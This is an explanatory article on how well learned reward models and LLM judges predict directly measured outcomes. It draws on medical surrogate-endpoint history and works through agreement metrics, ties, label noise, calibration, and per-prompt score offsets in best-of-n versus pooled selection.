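# Reliability of learned reward models as proxies for directly measured outcomes

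## What a learned scorer stands in for

Suppose a team has 10,000 responses from a customer-support chatbot and can pay experts to grade 200 of them. It wants to find the best response to each customer's question, or the thousand best examples for training the next version of the chatbot. For the other 9,800 responses, the team can use a learned scorer, a model that reads a response and outputs a number predicting how good it is or what effect it will have. That number stands in for the direct outcome, which might be an expert's grade, a passed test, or a customer who does not need to write in again.

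Teams use a learned score in place of a directly measured outcome because it costs less. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five versions of a language model on 4,961 questions from a public chatbot site. The direct outcome, a rating by a stronger model, GPT-5, cost 16 times as much as the score, and ratings by human experts would presumably cost even more. They also describe a case in which a team releases the version with the better score and users hate it. Such a team needs to know beforehand whether choosing by score leads to the same choices as measuring the outcome directly.

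### Kinds of scorer and how they learn

The most common kind of learned scorer is the reward model, which scores responses and usually learns from human judgements, so the meaning of its scores depends on those judgements. Developers typically build one by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, as Liu, Xu and colleagues describe in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

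Many reward models learn from pairs. An annotator reads two responses to the same question and marks the better one. Developers then assume, following a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Write x for the question, y+ for the response the annotator preferred, y- for the other one, and r for the score. The model gives the annotator's choice a probability of sigmoid(r(x,y+) - r(x,y-)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) turns any number into a probability. Training lowers the Bradley–Terry loss:

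-log sigmoid(r(x,y+) - r(x,y-))

If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the gap is 1, the probability is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to about 0.27 and the loss rises to about 1.31.

Other reward models learn from ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5, usually with the squared error as the loss, (predicted rating - actual rating)². If the annotator rated a response 4, predicting 3.5 gives a loss of 0.25 and predicting 2 gives a loss of 4.

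Pairwise loss and squared error penalise different mistakes. If two responses to one question are marked 4 and 2, and a model scores them 5 and 3, the order and the gap are both right, so the pairwise loss is only 0.13. But each score is one mark too high, so each squared error is 1. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the pairwise loss, which becomes a problem when a team compares scores across different questions.

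A judge is a general language model prompted to score a response or compare two, without needing to be trained as a judge. Usually the judge writes an assessment and software reads the score from the text. In one variant, the software prompts the judge to say whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Some teams also supply a rubric, or list of criteria. Liu and colleagues warn that if the rubric omits an important requirement, the score can mislead even when the written assessment reads well. Judges also have biases that don't come from the rubric, such as frequently giving higher scores to longer, more elaborate responses regardless of quality. Landesberg and Narayan use this bias to explain the release that users hated.

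The last kind, a predictor of success, learns from binary outcomes, such as whether a final answer is right or wrong. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For a solution it gave an 80% chance of being correct, the loss is 0.22 if the solution is correct and 1.61 if it is wrong.

Some predictors of success score each step of an unfinished mathematical solution by estimating the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. Developers often obtain the training labels by having a model complete the solution many times from that step and counting the successes. Other scorers predict whether the step itself is correct, and Liu and colleagues point out that a logically correct step need not make a correct final answer more likely. The two kinds of scorer could therefore give the same step different scores and both be accurate.

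### Three levels of direct outcome

The question of how good a response is, then, is incomplete until someone names the outcome, which can be measured at three levels. The first is a label on the item itself, such as an expert's judgment that a support reply is correct. The second is performance when someone uses the item, such as whether a customer who reads the reply contacts the company again within a week. The third is the performance of a model trained on the item, such as whether a chatbot resolves more tickets after training on a thousand such replies. An expert can label a reply in a few minutes. Measuring performance in use may require an experiment on live customers, and measuring the effect of training data requires training a model and then testing it.

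A scorer can rate a quality well even if that quality barely predicts the outcome. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, used 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown random groups of visitors different headlines for the same article. A judge rated each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get. Both the ratings and the click rates were precise, the ratings more so. Yet after a correction for measurement noise, differences in rating accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much one headline outperformed another in clicks. The judge may still have been excellent at rating clarity. The result is also not evidence against a judge asked to predict clicks directly.

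A reward model's success can also fail to carry over from use to training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a test in which a reward model mostly has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four. They tested 113 reward models, then used each one for best-of-n, which means sampling several responses to a question and keeping the highest-scored. Each model chose from 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between accuracy on *RewardBench 2* and best-of-n performance was 0.87.

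Then they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, in which a language model (the policy) writes responses and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The labels were a much poorer guide here. Reward models with top test scores often failed to improve the policy if their developers had built them from a different line of language models than the policy's. A team that picked the reward model with the highest test score would probably have done well at choosing answers, but could have run the training without improving its policy.

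### Surrogate endpoints and Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Waiting for deaths or heart attacks makes a trial long and expensive, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. They call the stand-in a surrogate endpoint.

The best-known failure involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with ventricular arrhythmia, an irregular rhythm in the heart's lower chambers, have almost four times the risk of dying from cardiac complications. Three drugs suppressed these irregular beats. Although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for severe cases, and more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them.

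The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial checked this by randomly assigning 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack to a placebo or to one of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide. It admitted only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment was working as measured by the surrogate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

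Fleming and DeMets recount the case in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), where they write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A drug can improve the surrogate without affecting the process that kills patients, or it can cause harm through a mechanism that doesn't involve the surrogate. They could only speculate about which had happened with the heart drugs.

A stronger correlation would not have made the inference safe. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) uses a diagram to show the extreme case, in which the correlation is perfect. To add numbers to the diagram, suppose that harm always equals the surrogate in the control group and is always twice the surrogate in the treated group, so the correlation within each group is perfect. If the treatment lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 8, average harm rises from 10 to 16.

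Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a condition that excludes such cases: once you know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help you predict the true outcome. In the example above, the two groups would have to follow the same line. Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, since otherwise a drug that changed only the surrogate would look effective.

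Whether a surrogate meets the condition depends on which treatments are being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Cholesterol has the same limitation, since statins lower it and reduce heart disease, whereas combined hormone therapy lowers it and increases heart disease. Generalizing from a surrogate's failure requires the same care. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result of the arrhythmia trial to patients with quite different heart conditions.

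For a learned scorer, the "treatment" is whatever produced the candidate, such as a new version of the policy. Prentice's condition then requires that two responses with the same score have the same expected outcome, whichever version wrote them. A judge that reacts to one version's style violates this condition, and even a small violation can reverse the measured result. In a worked example from Schultzberg, a judge passes 90% of good support replies and correctly fails 95% of bad ones. A new version of the support agent raises the true share of good replies by two percentage points, to 65%, but the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good replies. The measured pass rate therefore falls by a quarter of a percentage point. The team would wrongly conclude that the new version is worse, and testing on more questions would make them more confident in that conclusion.

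Few scorers could fully meet Prentice's condition, which has also proved hard to apply in medicine. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Two weaker requirements look more workable for language models. One, from Landesberg and Narayan, is only that the outcomes predicted from the scores be right on average for each policy. They check this with a small sample of directly measured outcomes from each policy. They fitted a conversion from scores to outcomes on one policy, and it passed the check on three others but failed on a fourth, which they had set up to be unhelpful.

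Schultzberg instead looks at past changes to a product and asks whether the changes that raised the score more also improved the outcome more. This is logically independent of Prentice's condition. The condition can hold perfectly within every change while the amount of outcome gained per point of score varies from one change to the next, so that the history is no guide. The history can also be a good guide when the condition fails. To use this approach, a team needs a record of comparable changes for which it measured both the score and the outcome, and the next change has to resemble them. Heavy selection on the score can itself disrupt the relation between the two, as Goodhart's law predicts.

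### Task prompts, instructions and held-out outcomes

A task prompt is one question or request to which a model responds, such as "Why was I charged twice?" An instruction is reusable wording that a team adds to many task prompts to improve the responses, such as "Check the refund policy before replying." An expert can grade one response by reading it, but measuring how good an instruction is means grading the responses it leads to across all the task prompts it will accompany. Trying 50 instructions on 200 task prompts already means grading 10,000 responses. This amount of grading makes a learned scorer for instructions attractive, but it also makes the scorer laborious to check.

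Checking a scorer requires direct outcomes that it was not trained on. A large model can fit 200 expert grades almost perfectly and still be useless on the other 9,800 responses. The team should therefore set aside some grades before training, perhaps 50 of the 200, and use them only for checking. It should also split the data by task prompt, because the scorer will look better than it is if it trained on other responses to the prompts used in the check. If the team tries thirty scorers on the 50 held-out grades and keeps the best one, it needs new grades to measure how good that scorer is, because it has already used the 50 to choose it.

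Public tests of reward models have this problem on a larger scale. Malik and colleagues observe that most take their prompts from the same tests developers later use to measure finished language models, so a correlation between the two may partly reflect the overlap. For *RewardBench 2*, they drew about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations with real users and checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop must come from the harder format rather than from removing contamination, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time with four responses and half the time with two. Even clean held-out outcomes cover only the kind of material they came from. If the 50 spare grades are all for English billing questions, they don't show how the scorer will do under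 distribution shift, when the questions arrive in Portuguese or a new policy writes the replies.

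## How agreement with measured outcomes is calculated

A team can compare scores with held-out outcomes for the same responses in several ways, and a scorer can do almost perfectly on one measure and worse than chance on another. For example, a scorer might rate two responses to each of two task prompts. The responses to the first prompt have outcomes of 0.9 and 0.8 and get scores of 0.8 and 0.9. The responses to the second have outcomes of 0.2 and 0.1 and get scores of 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation between scores and outcomes across all four responses is 0.96, but the worse response gets the higher score on both prompts.

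### Measures and the decisions they inform

Developers often report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely scores (s) and outcomes (o) follow a straight line:

r = sum of (s - mean s)(o - mean o) / sqrt(sum of (s - mean s)² × sum of (o - mean o)²)

In the example each of the four products is 0.12 and each sum of squares is 0.5, so r = 0.48/0.5 = 0.96.

Rank correlations use only the order. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau takes every pair of responses and subtracts the share in the wrong order from the share in the right order. Pairwise accuracy is simply the share in the right order:

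pairwise accuracy = pairs where (s1 - s2)(o1 - o2) > 0 / all pairs compared

When there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one. Both depend on which pairs are included. In the example, accuracy is 67% over all six pairs but zero on the two that compare responses to the same prompt. The other four pairs compare responses to different prompts, and best-of-n only requires choosing among responses to the same prompt.

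Other measures start from the choice itself. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the highest-scored response also has the best outcome. It treats a near miss and a terrible choice alike. To measure the size of the loss, let V be the average outcome of the responses that a rule chooses. Then:

regret = V(perfect) - V(score)

recovery = (V(score) - V(random)) / (V(perfect) - V(random))

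Regret is in the same units as the outcome. Recovery adjusts for how much there was to gain. This makes scorers easier to compare across collections but can make a trivial loss look serious. In the example, the outcome averages 0.55 with perfect choice, 0.50 with random choice and 0.45 with choice by score.

When a team keeps the best K responses from a pool, the overlap of selected sets is the number of responses ranked in the top K by both the scores and the outcomes, divided by K. Swapping a response for an equally good one lowers the overlap without making the selected set worse, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, multiply the share of responses swapped by the average difference in quality between the responses added and those removed.

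Calibration error measures whether the scores are right as numbers. The analyst sorts predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, and calculates:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |average prediction - average outcome|

In the example, scores and outcomes both average 0.15 in the lower bin and 0.85 in the upper one, so the error is zero.

| Measure | Decision it informs | Value in the example |
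|---|---|---|
| Overall Pearson correlation | Whether scores broadly track outcomes in a mixed collection | 0.96 |
| Overall Spearman and Kendall correlation | Whether to rank a mixed collection by score | 0.60 and 0.33 |
| Within-prompt pairwise accuracy | Which of two responses to one prompt to use | 0% |
| Top-1 accuracy | Whether to rely on the score when only the best response will do | 0% |
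| Recovery | Whether best-of-n is worth running with this scorer | -100% |
| Regret | Whether to pay for measurement instead | 0.10 |
| Overlap, keeping two of four | Whether to filter a pool by score | 100% |
| Calibration error, two bins | Whether to use the score as a forecast or threshold | 0 |

### Prompt means and residuals

The measures disagree because a score carries two kinds of information. For response i to prompt x, write the score as the average score for that prompt plus a residual, and do the same for the outcome:

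s(x,i) = S(x) + e(x,i)

o(x,i) = O(x) + u(x,i)

By construction, the residuals for each prompt sum to zero. To find the covariance, multiply the score's deviation from the overall mean, (S(x) - S) + e, by the outcome's deviation, (O(x) - O) + u. This gives four terms. Two of them multiply a residual by a quantity that is constant for the prompt, so they vanish when summed over that prompt's responses. What remains is:

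cov(s,o) = cov(S(x),O(x)) + cov(e,u)

The variance splits in the same way. Let B(s) and B(o) be the shares of the variance in scores and outcomes that lie between prompts. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives:

r = sqrt(B(s) × B(o)) × r(between) + sqrt((1 - B(s)) × (1 - B(o))) × r(within)

In the example, both shares are 0.98, the between-prompt correlation is 1 and the within-prompt correlation is -1, so r = 0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96. The scorer gets every choice within a prompt wrong, but its correlation is only 0.04 below the maximum of 1.

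Best-of-n selection depends only on the residuals, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response scores highest. Pooled selection also depends on the part of the score that all responses to a prompt share. So when the overall correlation is high, best-of-n choices can still be either good or terrible.

### A test on 5,000 prompts

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt came with four responses. Two were from the same Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. A judge gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. Landesberg then selected the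 highest-scoring response to each prompt (best-of-4), breaking ties at random.

The correlation between the scores and the reference labels was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts. Choosing responses by score achieved 21.0% recovery (95% interval: 18.9% to 23.3%) and found the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random guess among four.

Prompt means accounted for 74% of the variance in scores and 81% of the variance in labels. With those shares, the formula above gives the between-prompt correlation a weight of about 0.77 and the within-prompt correlation a weight of about 0.22. Agreement about which response to a prompt was better therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that ordered the responses to each prompt at random could still have reached about 0.41.

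Recovery was close to the within-prompt correlation, and in an idealised case the two are equal. Suppose outcomes o within a prompt follow a standard normal distribution, and the score is s = ρo + sqrt(1 - ρ²)z, where z is independent standard normal noise. The correlation is then ρ, and a response with score s has an expected outcome of ρs. Since scores and outcomes have the same distribution, the highest of n scores is on average as large as the highest of n outcomes. The response with the highest score therefore has an expected outcome ρ times that of the best response, so recovery is ρ for any n. Landesberg attributes the shortfall, 21% rather than 27%, to ties and other departures from this idealised case.

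Low recovery doesn't necessarily mean a large loss. Landesberg also replaced the judge's choice with the best response on a random 10%, 25% and 50% of prompts, which brought the average label to 0.785, 0.795 and 0.812. Extrapolating linearly to 0% and 100% gives about 0.78 for the judge's own choices and about 0.85 for perfect choices, a regret of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether that justifies measuring every response depends on how much a better response is worth.

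The reference labels were the GPT-5 ratings from Landesberg and Narayan's earlier study, not human votes. Recovery of 21.0% therefore means 21.0% of the gain available from choosing by those ratings.

Sources conflict on which model was the judge. Landesberg names GPT-5, run at temperature 0, a setting that minimises randomness. Landesberg and Narayan instead name the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano as the judge for the earlier work, and they report that GPT-5 did not offer temperature 0 at the time. The documentation for a public sample of the data, which Sood (2026) reanalysed in *From Scores to Signs*, also lists GPT-4.1-nano. In a separate pilot, Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 40 prompts, and recovery was 79.8%. The 21.0% figure therefore probably describes GPT-4.1-nano, in which case it is weak evidence about stronger judges.

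### Ties and pairwise judging

The judge gave identical scores to about 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. It used only about 20 distinct values, and 61% of the scores in Sood's sample were exactly 0.85. On 99% of prompts, at least two responses tied for the top score, so the judge could at best rule out some weaker responses, and the choice among the tied ones was random. If four responses have outcomes of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all receive the same score, the expected outcome of a random choice is only 0.74.

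Pairwise accuracy depends heavily on how the analyst counts these ties. If Landesberg left them out, the judge agreed with the labels on 67.6% of pairs. Counting each tie as half right gives 55.2%, which is the better guide to best-of-n, since a team has to pick one response and a random pick between two is right half the time. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on machine translation metrics, instead gives full credit when the metric and the human rater both record a tie, which suits a team that wants to know when two responses are equally good.

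Excluding ties can also leave mostly easy comparisons. Sood matched 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt and found that the judge was right on 84.6% of the 26 pairs that did not tie. Sood concludes that the judge is more useful for comparing responses than for measuring their quality. But 18 of those 26 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, and the judge got all 18 right. It got four of the other eight right, which is no better than chance, though eight pairs are too few to be conclusive.

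A tie might mean that the judge cannot distinguish two responses, or only that its scores are too coarse to show the difference. Landesberg tested this by presenting the judge with both responses together and having it choose the better one. On 7,000 pairs, this pairwise judging reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Most of the improvement came from previously tied pairs. When the scores tied but the labels differed, pairwise judging picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate, compared with 50% for random tie-breaking. Agreement on untied pairs rose much less, from 75.2% to 81.1%.

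The 61.2% is not comparable with the 21.0% from the best-of-4 test, because choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response. Also, if GPT-4.1-nano produced the original scores and GPT-5 made the comparisons, the experiment changed both the judge and the question, and the new judge had also produced the labels.

Pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring when Landesberg used it for best-of-4, comparing all six pairs among the four responses. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for pairwise judging and 26.2% for separate scoring. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%, respectively. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that determine the cost. Although both samples are small, they make the best-of-2 result a poor basis for choosing a best-of-4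 method.

A finer scale might not help much. In a simulation by Landesberg, reducing a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, whereas reducing it to five levels lowered recovery to 40.8%. The judge's repeated use of the same few scores seems to be a bigger problem than the number of scores available. Averaging five scores per response reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts in a 500-prompt subset, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Many of the ties must therefore have hidden little usable information.

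### Other judges and candidates

On a shared sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg found that overall correlation exceeded within-prompt correlation for all five judges tested. The consequences for best-of-4 varied widely:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
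| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Weak best-of-4 choices are clearly avoidable, but GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage because it is closely related to the model that produced the labels and could share its biases. In this sample, ranking the judges by overall correlation gives the same order as ranking them by recovery. A team would still need the recovery figures to know whether the best-of-4 choices were good.

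Landesberg also tried 512 mathematics problems with 32 solutions each, with correctness as the outcome. Prompt means accounted for only 30% of the variance in outcomes, so they could inflate the overall correlation less. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and recovery was still only 30%.

Measured agreement depends on the candidates as well as the judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set of four in the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four apart. In practice, teams often sample all their candidates from one policy, which can make them harder to distinguish. A pilot of that case had an overall correlation of 0.70 but recovery of 2.2%, though it covered only 24 prompts. A team should therefore check a scorer on candidates as similar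 to one another as those it will choose among.

### Intervals that resample whole prompts

The 24-prompt pilot contains 96 responses and 144 same-prompt pairs, but the pairs are not independent because responses to one prompt share its topic and difficulty, and each response appears in three pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how a group of results counts as one observation if they are perfectly correlated and as separate observations if they are uncorrelated. Ignoring positive correlation makes the reported interval too narrow.

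Resampling whole prompts avoids this error. Landesberg drew 5,000 prompts at random from the original 5,000, allowing repeats, kept all four responses to each, and recalculated the measure. Landesberg did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For pooled selection, the analyst must also choose the set again in each resample, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more conservative version that resamples groups and then the items within each group. This would be awkward for best-of-n because duplicated responses would leave some prompts with fewer distinct candidates, so the analyst would be measuring a choice among fewer than n responses.

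The correction for dependence between pairs can be modest. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals, six from each of 200 sets of background papers. Resampling the sets instead of the individual pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of the models unchanged. The correction would matter far more for Sood's comparisons across prompts, which turn 480 labelled responses into 111,400 pairs. Sood warns that treating those pairs as independent would greatly exaggerate the precision.

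*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against confidence intervals based on the usual normal approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that they can also fail when questions come in related groups. A sample of 50 held-out prompts with four responses each is better treated as closer to 50 data points than to 200.

### How noisy labels limit agreement

More prompts make an estimate more precise, but they don't remove errors in the labels. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, note that agreement between human raters was often below 77% on the three preference tasks they used. To see what this implies, suppose every pair of responses has a true order and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

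agreement = (1 - p)² + p²

Agreement of 77% implies that p is about 0.13. A perfect scorer would then match a single rater only 87% of the time. A scorer that is right on 80% of pairs would appear to be right on about 72%, because some of its correct answers would disagree with wrong labels and some of its mistakes would agree with them. If the raters share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, their errors are not independent and this calculation overstates the labels' accuracy.

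Random noise in the labels also lowers correlations, multiplying the true correlation by the square root of the labels' reliability, which is the share of their variance that isn't noise. Within-prompt correlation falls more because there is less real variation within prompts. In the 5,000-prompt test, 19% of the label variance lay within prompts. If 5 of those 19 percentage points were noise, a perfect scorer's correlation could be at most about 0.97 overall and sqrt(14/19), or about 0.86, within prompts. The real limit is unknown because Landesberg and Narayan ran GPT-5 with some randomness and had it rate each response only once.

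Noise in the labels also makes recovery look too low. The response with the highest label often has a label that is too high by chance, which makes perfect choice look more valuable than it is.

Agreement among human raters gives some sense of how closely a scorer can be expected to match them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared each rater's grade with the rounded average of the other raters' grades. On six collections, exact matches ranged from 51% to 73%. A judge may exceed these figures, because an average of several ratings is usually less noisy than one rating. On one collection of long answers, raters matched 55% of the time and every judge matched at least 65%. But a rule that ignored the text of the answers, and used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each one, matched 68% of the time.

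Agreement among judges is not a safe substitute for human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges agreed more with one another than with the labels on all seven collections with graded scales. Noise in the labels could cause this, but so could mistakes the judges share.

If several people have rated each item, a team can estimate the ceiling more carefully. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's raters into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to test the model. Using the same ratings for both would fit the ceiling to the noise in those ratings. Under this method, a model score clearly above the ceiling is a warning of leaked test labels or a faulty ceiling, not proof of superhuman performance.

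### Calibration and ranking

A well-calibrated score can be useless for choosing between responses. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a predictor can achieve zero calibration error by giving every item the average success rate, which makes ranking impossible. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual result (1 for success, 0 for failure), penalises such a predictor. If half the responses succeed, always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, while perfect prediction gives zero.

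Researchers usually check the calibration of a reward model's predicted probability that one response is better than another. *RewardUQ* (2026) calculates calibration error for these probabilities, and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the calculation to rankings of more than two responses. *WildReward* (2026) converts the gap between two responses' scores to a confidence with the formula sigmoid(a × gap + b). It fits a and b on half of a test set and reports an average calibration error below 3% on the other half. The conversion made the confidence more meaningful without changing which response had the higher score.

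Accuracy and calibration can improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 69.6% accuracy and 26.7% calibration error for a baseline on RewardBench, compared with 90.9% and 5.2% for its best model. But adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't improve their ranking. When Landesberg fitted a conversion from scores to labels that could never reverse the order of two scores, overall correlation rose by about 23% on average across the five judges, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

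Balashankar and colleagues use "calibrated" in a different sense. Their calibrated reward is the chance that a response outscores a random response from the original policy to the same prompt, counting a tie as half, which is roughly the response's percentile for that prompt. They scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, then plotted each score against its rank. If the scores had been percentiles, the points would have followed the diagonal. On most prompts the points were far from it, and the distance varied with the prompt. The same score could therefore mark an outstanding response to one prompt and an ordinary response to another. The plots compare scores only with other scores, so they don't show whether the highest-scored response is actually the best.

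Converting scores to percentiles within each prompt preserves their order, so best-of-n selection does not change. But it also gives every prompt the same average score, which removes any information about which prompts have better responses. In the four-response example, the scores for each prompt become 0.25 and 0.75. Within-prompt accuracy remains zero, while the overall correlation falls from 0.96 to -0.14. Keeping the two highest-scored responses from the pool would now give outcomes of 0.8 and 0.1, instead of 0.9 and 0.8 before the conversion.

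## Selecting responses across many prompts

A team that wants to keep the best 3,000 of its 10,000 support replies has to compare replies to different questions. A reward model trained on pairs of replies to the same question may never have learned to do this.

### The offset that pairwise training leaves free

Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every score:

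r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt, c(x) cancels out of the difference between the scores, so the Bradley–Terry loss, within-prompt pairwise accuracy and best-of-n choices all stay the same. It generally doesn't cancel when pooled selection compares responses to different prompts. In this example, a team wants to keep two of four responses:

| Response | Rating | Score | Score after adding 2 to prompt A |
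|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first | 4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Prompt A, second | 3 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Prompt B, first | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Prompt B, second | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The original scores order both pairs correctly. But the two highest scores both belong to prompt B, so the selected responses have a mean rating of 1.5, compared with 3.5 for the best possible selection and an average of 2.5 for random selection. Adding 2 to the scores for prompt A corrects the selection. The Bradley–Terry loss averages 0.39 per pair both before and after this change, so training does not favor the better set of scores.

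The offset is undetermined because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the Bradley–Terry model puts items on one scale only if comparisons connect them. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, their choices don't show which kind should score higher. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require the two responses to share a prompt. Comparisons across prompts would fix the offsets relative to one another, but annotators would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good program.

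In practice, the offsets are far from random. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts, averaged the scores for each prompt, and fitted a linear model to predict that average from the prompt alone. On held-out prompts, the linear model explained 46% to 59% of the variation in one reward model's averages, depending on which language model wrote the responses. They speculate that reward models learn a single scale because their training data cover many prompts with only a few responses each, or because some responses, such as refusals, get low scores whatever the prompt.

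Scores can be consistently too low for one kind of prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated responses, into a longer and a shorter half. All 17 scorers they tested gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, and for 10 of them the gap was clearly larger than the gap in human ratings. A team that filtered by these scores could discard good responses to long prompts.

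### Why prompt averages matter only for some choices

In Landesberg's study, agreement about prompt averages made a judge look better at best-of-n selection than it was. Best-of-n selects one response for every prompt, so identifying a prompt whose responses are all bad doesn't improve the selection. It can help when responses are pooled across prompts, because that prompt can then be skipped.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested instruction compliance with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that software can check, and generated six responses to each prompt. All six passed on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54, so on half of the prompts best-of-n could do no better than a random pick. But keeping 30% of the pooled responses takes only 974, and the 218 prompts where every response passed supply 1,308. A scorer that could identify those prompts could fill the selection with passing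 responses, even if it ranked the responses to each prompt at random.

An overall correlation is therefore more relevant to pooled selection than to best-of-n, but it doesn't measure the quality of the selected set. Their protocol, Poolwise, measures that quality directly. The team supplies the scores, the outcomes, the number of responses to keep and a tie-breaking rule that ignores the outcomes. Poolwise keeps the highest-scored responses and calculates their average outcome, which the team can compare with random selection and with selection by the outcomes themselves. It reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

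It also divides the shortfall from perfect selection into two parts. The allocation headroom is the improvement possible if someone who knows the outcomes decides how many responses to take from each prompt but keeps the scorer's order within each prompt. The ordering headroom is the rest of the shortfall. In the four-response example, the allocation headroom is 2.0 rating points and the ordering headroom is zero.

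They applied the protocol to six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The responses came from HelpSteer, an earlier collection in which one annotator rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The pool held four responses to each of 378 prompts, and each model selected the top 30%, or 454 responses. The selected responses had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for perfect selection. Relative to perfect selection, the models lost 0.36 to 0.48 points by taking responses from the wrong prompts (allocation headroom) and at most 0.055 points by misordering responses within a prompt (ordering headroom). Some of this headroom must be unreachable, because perfect selection also benefits from picking responses that were rated too high by chance.

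### Training on each prompt's average rating

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, squared error penalises a wrong offset. Let e be the error of each response, its score minus its rating. For the responses to one prompt:

mean of e² = mean of (e - mean e)² + (mean score - mean rating)²

The first term measures errors in the relative scores of the responses, and the second measures the error in the prompt's average. For prompt A in the example, the terms are 0.12 and 10.56. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the first term at 0.12 and lowers the second to 1.56.

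Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test whether learning the averages improves pooled selection. They trained reward models in three conditions:

- **Correct means:** the loss included both terms.
- **Permuted means:** the second term used the mean rating of a different prompt, chosen by shuffling.
- **Omitted means:** the loss included only the first term.

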